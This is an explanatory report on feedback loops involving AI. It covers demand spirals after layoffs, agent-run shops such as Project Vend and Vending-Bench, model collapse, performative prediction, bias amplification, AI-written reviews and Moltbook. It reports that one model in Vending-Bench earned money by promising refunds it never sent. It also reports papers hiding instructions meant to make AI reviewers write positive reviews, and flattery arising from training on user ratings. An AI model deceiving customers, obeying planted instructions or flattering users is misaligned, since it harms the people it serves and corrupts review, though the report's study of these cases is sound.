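When a company spends less on workers, it keeps the money or spends it on something else. In one of Citrini Research's examples, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Workers lose $30 million, AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the company keeps the other $15 million.

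If workers spend 80 cents of each dollar they earn, their spending falls by $24 million. If the AI suppliers spend their entire $15 million on chips, electricity, buildings and staff, total spending holds steady as long as the people who receive the remaining $15 million spend $9 million of it. Whether the spiral starts therefore depends largely on who gets the remaining $15 million.

Competition could force the company to pass the savings on through lower prices, which would leave its customers more to spend on other things. Earlier labor-saving inventions made people richer this way. But prices may not fall where sellers avoid competing, as some pricing agents have done in experiments. Lower prices also don't reduce existing debts, so a laid-off manager would still owe the same mortgage payment every month.

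The company could instead pay the money to its owners. Wealthy households generally spend a smaller share of an extra dollar than workers do, so consumption would probably fall. Their savings could still pay for new investment if firms saw a reason to invest.

Investment in AI is one such reason, and Citrini Research may have underestimated it. In its scenario of a 2028 crisis, the largest technology companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centers and other capital. The four companies' plans for 2026 already totaled about $180 billion a quarter. But this investment is small compared with consumer spending, which makes up roughly 70 percent of a US economy worth more than $30 trillion a year. A 5 percent fall in consumption would remove over $1 trillion a year, more than all four companies planned to invest. Much of what the companies buy also comes from abroad.

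The cost of computing power would also slow the replacement of workers. If companies everywhere tried to replace their staff at once, they would compete for a limited supply of chips and electricity, and prices would rise until some people were cheaper to employ than AI. This effect would weaken as suppliers built more capacity.

Governments and central banks could also replace lost demand. A central bank can cut interest rates so that households and firms borrow more, although lower rates also make data centers cheaper to build. Unemployment benefits begin without any new law, but they replace little of a high salary. California has long paid at most $450 a week, about 13 percent of what the product manager used to earn, for up to 26 weeks. Larger payments would need legislation. A legislature could tax the company's extra profit and give the money to the people it laid off, unless those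 who had gained blocked it.

Flight (2026) responded to Citrini Research's scenario within two days in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written for Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Flight argued that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals, according to Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026). Investors had apparently taken the scenario more seriously. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the fall in share prices that week might be the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

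A permanent spiral seems unlikely, because all of these responses would have to fail together for years. A temporary one is easier to imagine. Companies can lay people off within weeks, while price cuts, new industries and new laws take much longer. The gain could stay above one long enough to cause a bad recession, then fall as the slower responses took effect.

### What employment data show so far

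Employment has not fallen in the way Citrini Research described, but young people in some occupations are doing worse. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. A year earlier, they had reported a gap of 13 percent. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

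A growing gap among the youngest workers would fit slower hiring better than mass layoffs. It would also have little effect on consumer spending at first, because people in their early twenties earn and spend relatively little. Displacement of workers in their forties, with mortgages and children, would be a much stronger sign of the spiral.

These comparisons cannot settle the argument about demand, because they measure how exposed workers fare relative to other workers. If layoffs reduced spending everywhere, both groups would lose jobs and the gap between them might hardly change. The gap could also have causes besides AI, such as companies cutting back after hiring too many people.

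The effect on supply has been modest too. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profits stayed at 37 percent. In software, where AI has spread furthest, the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

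The growth models do not yet apply if AI adds little to output, and the spiral has not begun if AI replaces few workers. The 2026 evidence is consistent with both the growth and the spiral being at an early stage, but also with neither ever becoming strong.

### Can an agent run a business that pays for itself?

An agent that ran a profitable business could in principle complete the whole loop on a small scale, using its revenue to buy stock, pay for its own computing power and expand. Suleyman's imagined agent, which turns $100,000 into $1 million, would have to do roughly this, but real attempts have been much smaller.

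In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In the experiment, called Project Vend, the agent searched for suppliers, set prices and talked to customers over the office's messaging system. People from Andon Labs stocked the shelves. The agent began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

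The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. Newer models with better tools for tracking stock and customers ran shops in several cities and made a profit in most weeks. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to keep the first one disciplined, but it often approved generous treatment of customers too. Making the first agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more. The shop remained easy to exploit. When The Wall Street Journal tried a version in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agents to give away most of the stock, including a PlayStation, and the business lost over $1,000.

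Andon Labs also built a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the original version, published in 2025, an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its worst run finished below $500, and some agents misread a delivery date and never recovered. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a harder version that simulates a full year, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. The model earned part of its money dishonestly, for instance by promising customers refunds it never sent, and real customers would eventually stop buying from such a business.

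Project Vend's later profits show that an agent can sell goods for more than they cost. To fund itself, an agent would also have to pay for everything else it needs to operate. In Project Vend, the owners supplied the premises, the starting money and the people who carried boxes, and they rebuilt the agent's tools when it failed. Anthropic has not published accounts showing that sales covered all of this and the cost of running the models.

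The shop's income also came from people with jobs. If many shops like it replaced their staff, each would still depend on wages that other employers paid, unless its customers became the owners of machines or agents that spend their own money rather than a person's.

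## What happens when machines write what people and machines learn from?

In the older loop, people wrote, other people read and judged their work, and those judgments influenced what anybody wrote next. Editors turned down articles, readers lent books to friends, and scientists cited some papers and ignored others. New writers learned mostly from the work that survived. The loop was slow, and many people with different tastes took part.

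AI now takes part in every step of the feedback loop. Chatbots draft text, recommendation systems choose what people see, and language models summarize, score and review it. Models also learn from the result, because developers train them largely on text from the web. Even labels meant to record human judgments may come from machines. Kolt and colleagues warn that people paid to label training data may pass the work to an AI model.

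Machine-written text can become an input again as training data, which takes months to affect the next model. People and other agents can also read it directly, and it can affect them within seconds.

### A model that learns only from the previous model

Suppose a series of models learns the distribution of people's heights. Heights follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, with an average of 170 centimeters and a standard deviation of 10 centimeters (a variance of 100). The first model fits a bell curve to the heights of 100 people. The second uses no data from people and instead fits a new curve to 100 heights drawn from the first model's curve. The third does the same with the second's curve, and so on.

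Each model uses maximum likelihood, which means it picks the curve that makes its sample most probable. That curve's variance is the average squared distance of the 100 heights from their own average. Any sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true one, so this method underestimates the variance, on average by a factor of (n − 1)/n for n heights. With 100 heights, the expected variance shrinks by 1 percent a generation:

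expected variance after t generations = 100 × 0.99^t

After 100 generations the variance is about 37, or a standard deviation of about 6 centimeters. This narrowing affects rare cases most. In the original population, about one person in 44 is taller than 190 centimeters. With the smaller variance and the same average, only about one in 2,000 would be. The average also drifts, because each sample's average differs slightly from the previous one and nothing corrects the difference. After 100 generations it has typically moved by about 8 centimeters.

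Statisticians can remove the underestimate by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance at 100 forever. But in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved that even then the variance of any one sequence of models eventually shrinks to zero. Both results hold because a few sequences with enormous variance keep the average up while the variance of nearly all the others shrinks. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that developers should give little weight to averages over many sequences, since in practice they train only one.

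Words can disappear in a similar way. A word that occurs once in every million words, on average, has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of a million words. A model that only copies the frequencies in that sample will never use the word, and neither will models trained only on its output. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time a word takes to vanish is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original text.

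### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse. They tested it on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they trained further on Wikipedia articles. Each model then generated a dataset of the same size to train the next. Errors increased over the generations. Later models produced more of the text that the first model rated as likely, along with some text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about translations into more than 100 languages. Performance fell only slightly when each round of training included a random 10 percent of the original data.

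Developers keep old web data when they train new models. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared adding each generation's synthetic data to all the earlier data with using it to replace the earlier data. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Errors rose every time with replacement, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. The larger amount of data did not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large but purely synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly.

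A simple linear model shows why. If each generation adds the same amount of data to what is already there, the batch from generation i makes up 1/i of the total, so the squared error it adds shrinks in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded however many generations there are. If each generation's data replaces the earlier data instead, every generation adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit.

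In an experiment with pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data still produced men and women but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. The experiments also used small models trained on children's stories or photographs of celebrities, which differ from a leading developer's data.

By 2025 much of the dispute was about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Suppose a model's error rises from 10 to 13 over several generations because of synthetic data, then stays there. The model has collapsed if any such increase counts, but not if error must grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues describe two teams who read the same graph in these two ways. They expect no catastrophic failure under realistic conditions, but they expect models to lose some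 rare material, which could harm minority groups most. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, two of the paper's four authors, also worked on the accumulation study, so this is not a fully independent verdict on it.

Other researchers are less reassured. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which collapse persisted even with a mix of real and synthetic data, and another arguing that accumulation only delays it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) sets a demanding standard by comparing a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. Still, both sides agree that models need some real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and much of the research it reviews recommends keeping enough real data in the mix.

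It also helps to train only on output that passes a check, such as a computer test of whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is right. Kolt and colleagues note that synthetic data was central to reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. But *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the proposed remedies assume a developer who controls the loop, knows which model produced the data, or has labels for it. No such test can determine whether an essay or a joke is good, and AI-written text on the web rarely comes with a label.

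Leading models have kept improving while machine-written text has spread, which is evidence against a sudden collapse. It is weaker evidence against the loss of rare words, minority dialects and unusual opinions, because most benchmarks barely measure them.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Models can also change the facts that later models learn from. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and three other computer scientists worked out what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on data the model has influenced.

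Suppose a bank predicts what percentage of a group of borrowers will default, and charges more when the prediction is higher. Larger payments push some borrowers into default. If 5 percent would default at the lowest interest rate, and each predicted point adds 0.4 points, then

actual default rate = 5 + 0.4 × predicted default rate

The bank first predicts that 5 percent of borrowers will default, and 7 percent do. It retrains the model and predicts 7 percent, and 7.8 percent default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 8.3 percent. An auditor who then compared predictions with outcomes would find no error, although the bank's own pricing causes 3.3 of the 8.3 percentage points.

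Perdomo and his colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They proved that retraining leads to a stable model if people's behavior responds weakly enough to the predictions, and that a stable model need not be the best one. For example, the bank might earn more by charging less. If each predicted point added more than one actual point, the predictions would climb until the bank stopped lending to the group and no longer collected repayments that could show the model was wrong.

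Retraining every night would hardly speed up this loop, because borrowers take months or years to default. But when a website predicts that a video will be popular and therefore shows it to more people, the prediction can come true within hours.

### Loops between people and AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether a small human bias grows as it passes through an AI system. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers chose it 65 percent of the time.

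The program amplified the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, its own bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it called every group sad, because the bias was the only pattern it could use.

New participants then judged faces, saw another answer, and could change their own. The table shows how often their first answer, before they saw the other one, was "more sad".

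| Whose answers they saw | What they were told | "More sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's | An AI's | Rose from 50.7% to 61.4% |
| The AI's | Another person's | Rose from 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Other people's | An AI's | Rose from 49.0% to 54.6% |
| Other people's | Other people's | Averaged 51.5%, with no significant rise |

Both the AI's stronger bias and people's readiness to follow an AI contributed. Participants changed their answer in 33 percent of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11 percent with a person.

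On average, the bias roughly doubled in a single pass, from about 3 points in the first group to about 6 in the last. The experiment does not show that the bias would keep doubling, because nobody trained a second program on the last group's answers. Judging faces in half a second also gives people little to reason about and no stake in being right. People who worked alone tended to lose their initial bias with practice, a balancing effect that the AI overrode.

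The loop can also improve judgment. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were traveling to the right. With an algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high, people's own estimates went from an average of 0.6 points too high to 2.7. An accurate algorithm reduced their typical error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two effects were similar in relative size, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, so they underestimated the biased one's influence.

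Opinions are harder to study because there is no correct answer to compare them with. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and three other researchers proposed that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from what users write. They simulated this loop with language models and also examined many real ChatGPT conversations. The variety of ideas in users' messages dropped after OpenAI released new versions of its models, and stayed lower. The timing fits the hypothesis, but other things may have changed with each release, including who used the chatbot and for what. Narrower conversations also do not prove that people's beliefs narrowed.

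Variety among models might counteract such narrowing, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues. Users' preferences may work against that variety. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and because people like to hear that they are right, following those ratings would produce more flattery. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel, but more trusting of the AI and more inclined to prefer it.

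### When AI writes and AI judges

Job applications used to carry information partly because they took effort. In a 2025 study, Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye examined an online labor market that had introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access wrote letters that matched the job better and heard back from more employers. But across the market, the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply from an employer fell by 51 percent. Employers turned to signals that were harder to produce, such as a worker's record of past jobs. This balancing response makes things harder for people without a record.

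People also apply for more jobs when applying takes less effort. If 1,000 people apply for 10 jobs each and there are 100 openings, each opening attracts 100 applications, and 1 percent of applications succeed. If everyone uses an agent to apply for 50 jobs, the same 100 openings attract 500 applications each and only 0.2 percent succeed, which gives everyone a reason to send still more. Employers who cannot read 500 applications have a reason to let a model screen them.

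The screening model may then favor its own writing. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang (2025) had language models compare résumés of similar quality and found that the models usually chose the ones they had written. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. If applicants noticed, they would switch to the employer's model, and their résumés would become more alike. Simple changes that made it harder for a model to recognize its own writing cut the bias by more than half, so employers can weaken this loop without giving up automated screening.

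Scientific publishing has a similar problem. In November 2025, *Nature* reported that Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, had analyzed papers and reviews from ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. Pangram classified 21 percent of the reviews as fully AI-generated, but only about 1 percent of the papers. Detection software makes mistakes, and a reviewer may have formed an opinion before asking a model to write it up. Some authors have tried to exploit automated reviewers. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 papers with hidden instructions to AI, such as to give a positive review.

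Conferences ask several reviewers to judge each paper so that their independent errors partly cancel. If three reviewers rely on the same model and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second and third reviews add little, because averaging the scores reduces the error variance by only 13 percent, compared with 67 percent for independent errors. Accepted papers may later become training data for that model.

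AI can also help reviewers while leaving the judgment to them. At ICLR 2025, organizers gave randomly chosen reviewers AI-written suggestions for making their reviews clearer and more specific, and 27 percent of those who received suggestions revised their reviews.

### How much of Moltbook was unprompted?

Agents can influence each other as they work, without retraining. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in a test had influenced one another through messages nobody had planned. The largest public example is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. People could read it but were not supposed to post. Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity.

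Most agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent on a schedule, usually every four hours or more. The agent then reads the site and decides whether to write something. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used this schedule to estimate which agents were acting on their own. If an agent's posts come 4, 5, 4 and 5 hours apart, the schedule probably triggered them. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 15 hours, a person may have intervened. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's gaps by their average, which gives 0.11 in the first case and 1.35 in the second. Agents below 0.5 were counted as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

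Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15 percent appeared autonomous and 55 percent human-influenced, while 30 percent fell in between. None of six widely shared themes, including the religion and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous agent. One theme, agents' talk of "my human", echoed suggestions in the site's instruction file.

These percentages are rough. Li had no confirmed cases to check the method against, and 82 percent of agents had posted too little to classify. An agent that wakes regularly but often doesn't post will also look irregular, and a person can schedule posts. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, but Li reports in one place that human-operated agents returned first and in another that scheduled agents did. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public records alone cannot establish how much people prompted the agents. By contrast, *Does Socialization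 Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that no human users took part.

Other evidence supports Li's general conclusion. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and a security flaw let anyone post as any agent. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, CNBC reported that posting seemed to follow explicit human direction. Four accounts, probably run by one person, wrote about a third of the comments Li initially collected, almost all on a single day.

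The agents also responded to each other very little, so the feedback loop between them was weak. Li cites a study in which over 93 percent of comments received no reply and about a third of messages copied popular templates. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 percent in human networks. A stronger loop may have run through the human audience, whose excitement gave owners a reason to prompt their agents for similar posts. Posts about consciousness fell from 10 percent of the total to 4 percent after the shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

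Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. Meta executive Vishal Shah described the site as a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners", as The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* reported. Such a registry would identify whose agent wrote a post. To show whether the owner had asked for the post, the site would also have to record what triggered the agent and what instructions it had received.

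## Where do these loops still have to wait for people?

However fast agents work, a loop has to wait each time it reaches a step that people perform. After Moltbook's shutdown, its agents could not return until their owners reconnected them by hand. People also stocked the shelves in Project Vend, and they still choose the research priorities at OpenAI.

### The arithmetic of one slow step

Suppose a company needs ten days to change a product: nine to design, build and test the change, and one for a manager to approve it. If AI did the first nine days' work instantly, the cycle would still take a day, so the company could go at most ten times as fast. More generally, if a fraction s of the original time stays the same and the rest becomes f times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

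1 / (s + (1 − s)/f)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the American computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with several processors in 1967. In the example, where s is 0.1, making the other work 10 times as fast makes the whole cycle 5.3 times as fast, and making it 100 times as fast raises the overall speedup to 9.2. From there, another tenfold improvement in the AI would raise the speedup only to 9.9. Halving the manager's day instead would raise it to about 17.

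Even the tenfold limit assumes the manager can keep up. If each approval takes her a full day's work, she used to spend one day in ten on approvals and now spends every day on them. A second stream of changes would need a second manager, or the changes would pile up.

### When every task is needed

Charles Jones (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole economies in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He calls essential tasks that hold back production "weak links." People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, partly because they still have to decide what to compute.

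Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, start from a formula in which production needs every task. If Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the outputs of the separate tasks, total output is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + ...)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti assume it is below one. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes

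1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + ...

With ten tasks that each produce 100, total output is 10. If AI makes the output of nine of them unlimited, total output rises to 100, which is the same tenfold limit as in the product cycle.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, give the limit for any σ below one. If AI makes unlimited the tasks that account for a share θ of production costs, output grows at most by a factor of

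(1 − θ)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay. At a σ of 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore make the economy only about 2 percent larger. The post also describes an example from Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of everything that goes into production, and output rises by 19 percent. The formula gives 19 percent if σ is 0.2, but output would double if σ were 0.5. The size of the limit therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists find hard to measure.

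Weak links also lower a loop's gain. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI does half the work. At first, a 1 percent increase in the output of AI's tasks raises total output by 0.5 percent. Once the output of those tasks has grown tenfold, another 1 percent increase raises total output by only about 0.09 percent. A loop's gain is the product of several elasticities, including this one. A loop that runs through such production therefore loses more than four-fifths of its gain as AI improves, unless people's tasks improve too or AI takes them over.

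Historically, automating more tasks seems to have mattered most for productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US businesses would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023 if they had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with existing machines still improving. The estimate depends on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when.

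Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future include a loop in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. These numbers come from a preliminary draft and have already changed. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an earlier draft had output 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion only after 2100. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Much of the disagreement is about when machines will take over the last essential tasks.

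Weak links may not slow harmful uses of AI. Jones points out that breaking a single link can do great damage, so someone using AI to attack a financial system does not have to wait until AI can do every task in it.

### What the loops wait for

The remaining waits have different causes, and better AI would remove only some of them.

| What the loop waits for | Example | Could better AI remove the wait? |
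|---|---|---|
| Someone to check work whose quality is hard to measure | Reviewing the design of a program | Largely, if its judgment becomes reliable |
| Construction, growth or experiment | A clinical trial | It could shorten the wait or make some trials unnecessary |
| Someone who is legally responsible | An executive certifying accounts | No, unless lawmakers change the rule |
| Customers' time | Learning to use a new app | It could shorten the search for a product but not the use of it |
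| A change in how an organization works | Reassigning jobs after automation | It could help with planning, but managers have to choose to do it |

The wait for people to check AI's work is the easiest to underestimate. In Demirer and colleagues' model, AI's output is useless until a person reviews it, unless automation is complete, so reviewers' time limits how much output a company can use. Making the output easier to check raises that limit, even if the AI produces no more. The economist Unger and the computer scientist Narayanan propose "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so that a person can step in partway through instead of judging a finished product.

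Physical work sets firmer limits. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, accepts that experiments can be a bottleneck but expects AI to help design them, interpret the results and choose which to run next. It could also help design robots. But a trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years. A shortage of computing power for experiments also limits AI research.

Legal responsibility can make a loop wait for people even when their task may take only seconds. In the United States, the chief executive and finance chief of a public company must personally certify its financial reports. AI could prepare the accounts overnight, and the two executives could sign them without reading them, but they take longer because they could face penalties if the accounts are wrong. A more capable AI might give them the confidence to sign sooner, but only a change in the law could remove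 the need for their certification. People also add some delays on purpose, as exchanges do with trading halts.

### What happened when software got cheaper to write

Researchers can measure these waits best in software, because developers' tools record each step. Developers write code and save related changes as a "commit". They then bundle commits into a "pull request" to ask others to review the changes before they become part of the project. Finally, they publish a new version of the program, called a "release".

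Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and collaborate on code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who used all three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

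| Measure of activity | Level with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI may write longer code than people do for the same purpose, which could explain some of the drop from lines to files. The later drops fit the weak-link model. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.25 between one step's output and the human effort the next step needs. If the earlier step accounts for half of the next one, unlimited output from it raises the next step's output by only 26 percent. Multiplying the earlier step's output by 2.8 already gives a 24 percent increase. This calculation holds human effort fixed, so it leaves out developers who use time saved on writing to review more code.

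There is another gap between releasing software and getting customers to use it. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more slowly in Google Play, while it has hardly changed on SourceForge, a site for free software. But total use of new apps in their first three months, which Demirer and colleagues measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them, but the researchers could not tell which from their data. They also did not include software that companies write for their own use.

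### A company that doubled its output

A company can avoid waiting for reviewers by using fewer of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests (changes added to the company's code) per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on spending for commercial AI tools.

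The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The announcement itself changed little. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept growing as the developer used it more. Other things also changed at the company, so He and colleagues compared each developer with others there in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so even this estimate is uncertain. He and colleagues consider the results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company was so favorable to AI.

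Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Because the total also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Changes labeled as written by AI took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging.

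Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence against security holes or hard-to-maintain code, which can take years to cause trouble. Merging also comes before release, so the doubling does not show how much more useful software customers received.

Reviews are also scarce in open-source projects, where *On Autopilot* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged pull requests written by people with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. So at least in software, companies and volunteers can often choose not to wait for a reviewer, even before AI is good enough to replace one.

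### How fast will organizations change?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that how fast AI spreads depends more on institutions than on inventions. A developer can release a new model in a day, but other organizations then have to build products around it, learn where it fails and change their procedures. They have to move especially carefully where mistakes are dangerous.

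The history of earlier technologies supports this argument. Jones notes that electricity and computers took decades to have a large economic effect, partly because factories needed new layouts and organizations had to change. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* likewise says that such technologies showed up in economic data years or decades later, after businesses had adapted. Unger and Narayanan add that AI could develop in directions other than full automation. They report that a small but growing number of businesses have turned to tools that work with people after disappointing attempts at automation.

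Adoption figures can support either a slower or a faster forecast. According to the Census Bureau, the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. It would reach half in a little under five years if it kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, and in less than three if it kept growing by the same proportion. But a firm that uses AI to draft emails counts the same as one whose agents place orders without approval.

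Competition is one reason to expect faster change. A firm that removes a slow human step can deliver sooner and charge less, which pressures its rivals to do the same. Hammond and colleagues made a similar point about trading firms. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase, according to He and colleagues, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. The reward for removing a step also grows as that step becomes scarcer. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones uses weak links to explain why. AI can read scans, but radiologists also do other work, and their higher pay gives hospitals a stronger reason to automate that work as well.

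New firms might not have to reorganize. A firm built around agents can design its work without a daily meeting or a chain of approvals, while an older rival has to persuade people to give them up. Results from the software company give this idea some indirect support. AI raised developers' output by 44 percent in collections of code started since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the 12 percent increase was not statistically significant. The newer code also used more modern technology, so the difference may not be due to its age.

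A firm built around agents still has to get permits, wait for deliveries and win customers from established companies. It would therefore have the greatest advantage where a product is digital and the law does not require a person to approve it. Even there, its growth could be hard to notice at first. If such firms had 0.1 percent of a market and tripled their share every year, they would have 8 percent after four years and 73 percent after six.

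One way to test the two views is to measure how much of AI's effect reaches the end of a process as tools improve. In the GitHub study, autocomplete raised commits by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 180 and 30 percent. The gain in releases therefore fell from about 28 percent of the gain in commits to 17 percent. If firms were quickly removing the human steps between commits and releases, that proportion should start to rise. It has not risen yet, but firms have had little time to reorganize around the newest agents.

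Comparing new firms with older ones would help too. If new firms in a trade need far fewer hours of human work for each sale and are taking customers from older ones, competition is working as the faster view predicts. If new firms have this advantage only in trades where no law requires a person's approval, those laws are probably holding back the other trades. If new firms are as slow as old ones even in lightly regulated trades, the delay more likely comes from customers, physical work or the difficulty of checking AI's output.

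Researchers could measure this reliance on people more directly by surveying firms about how many steps in a process need a person and how long work waits at each. They would also have to follow the firms for several years, because a company that stops reviewing AI's work may start again after a serious failure.

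## What influence do people lose when a loop no longer needs them, and what could replace it?

A company that cannot release a product without its reviewers has to take their objections seriously. If an AI agent takes over the reviewing, the product comes out sooner, but the reviewers can no longer delay it. Workers, customers, taxpayers and officials also get part of what they want because others need their cooperation, and they could lose influence in the same way.

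### How being needed gives people influence

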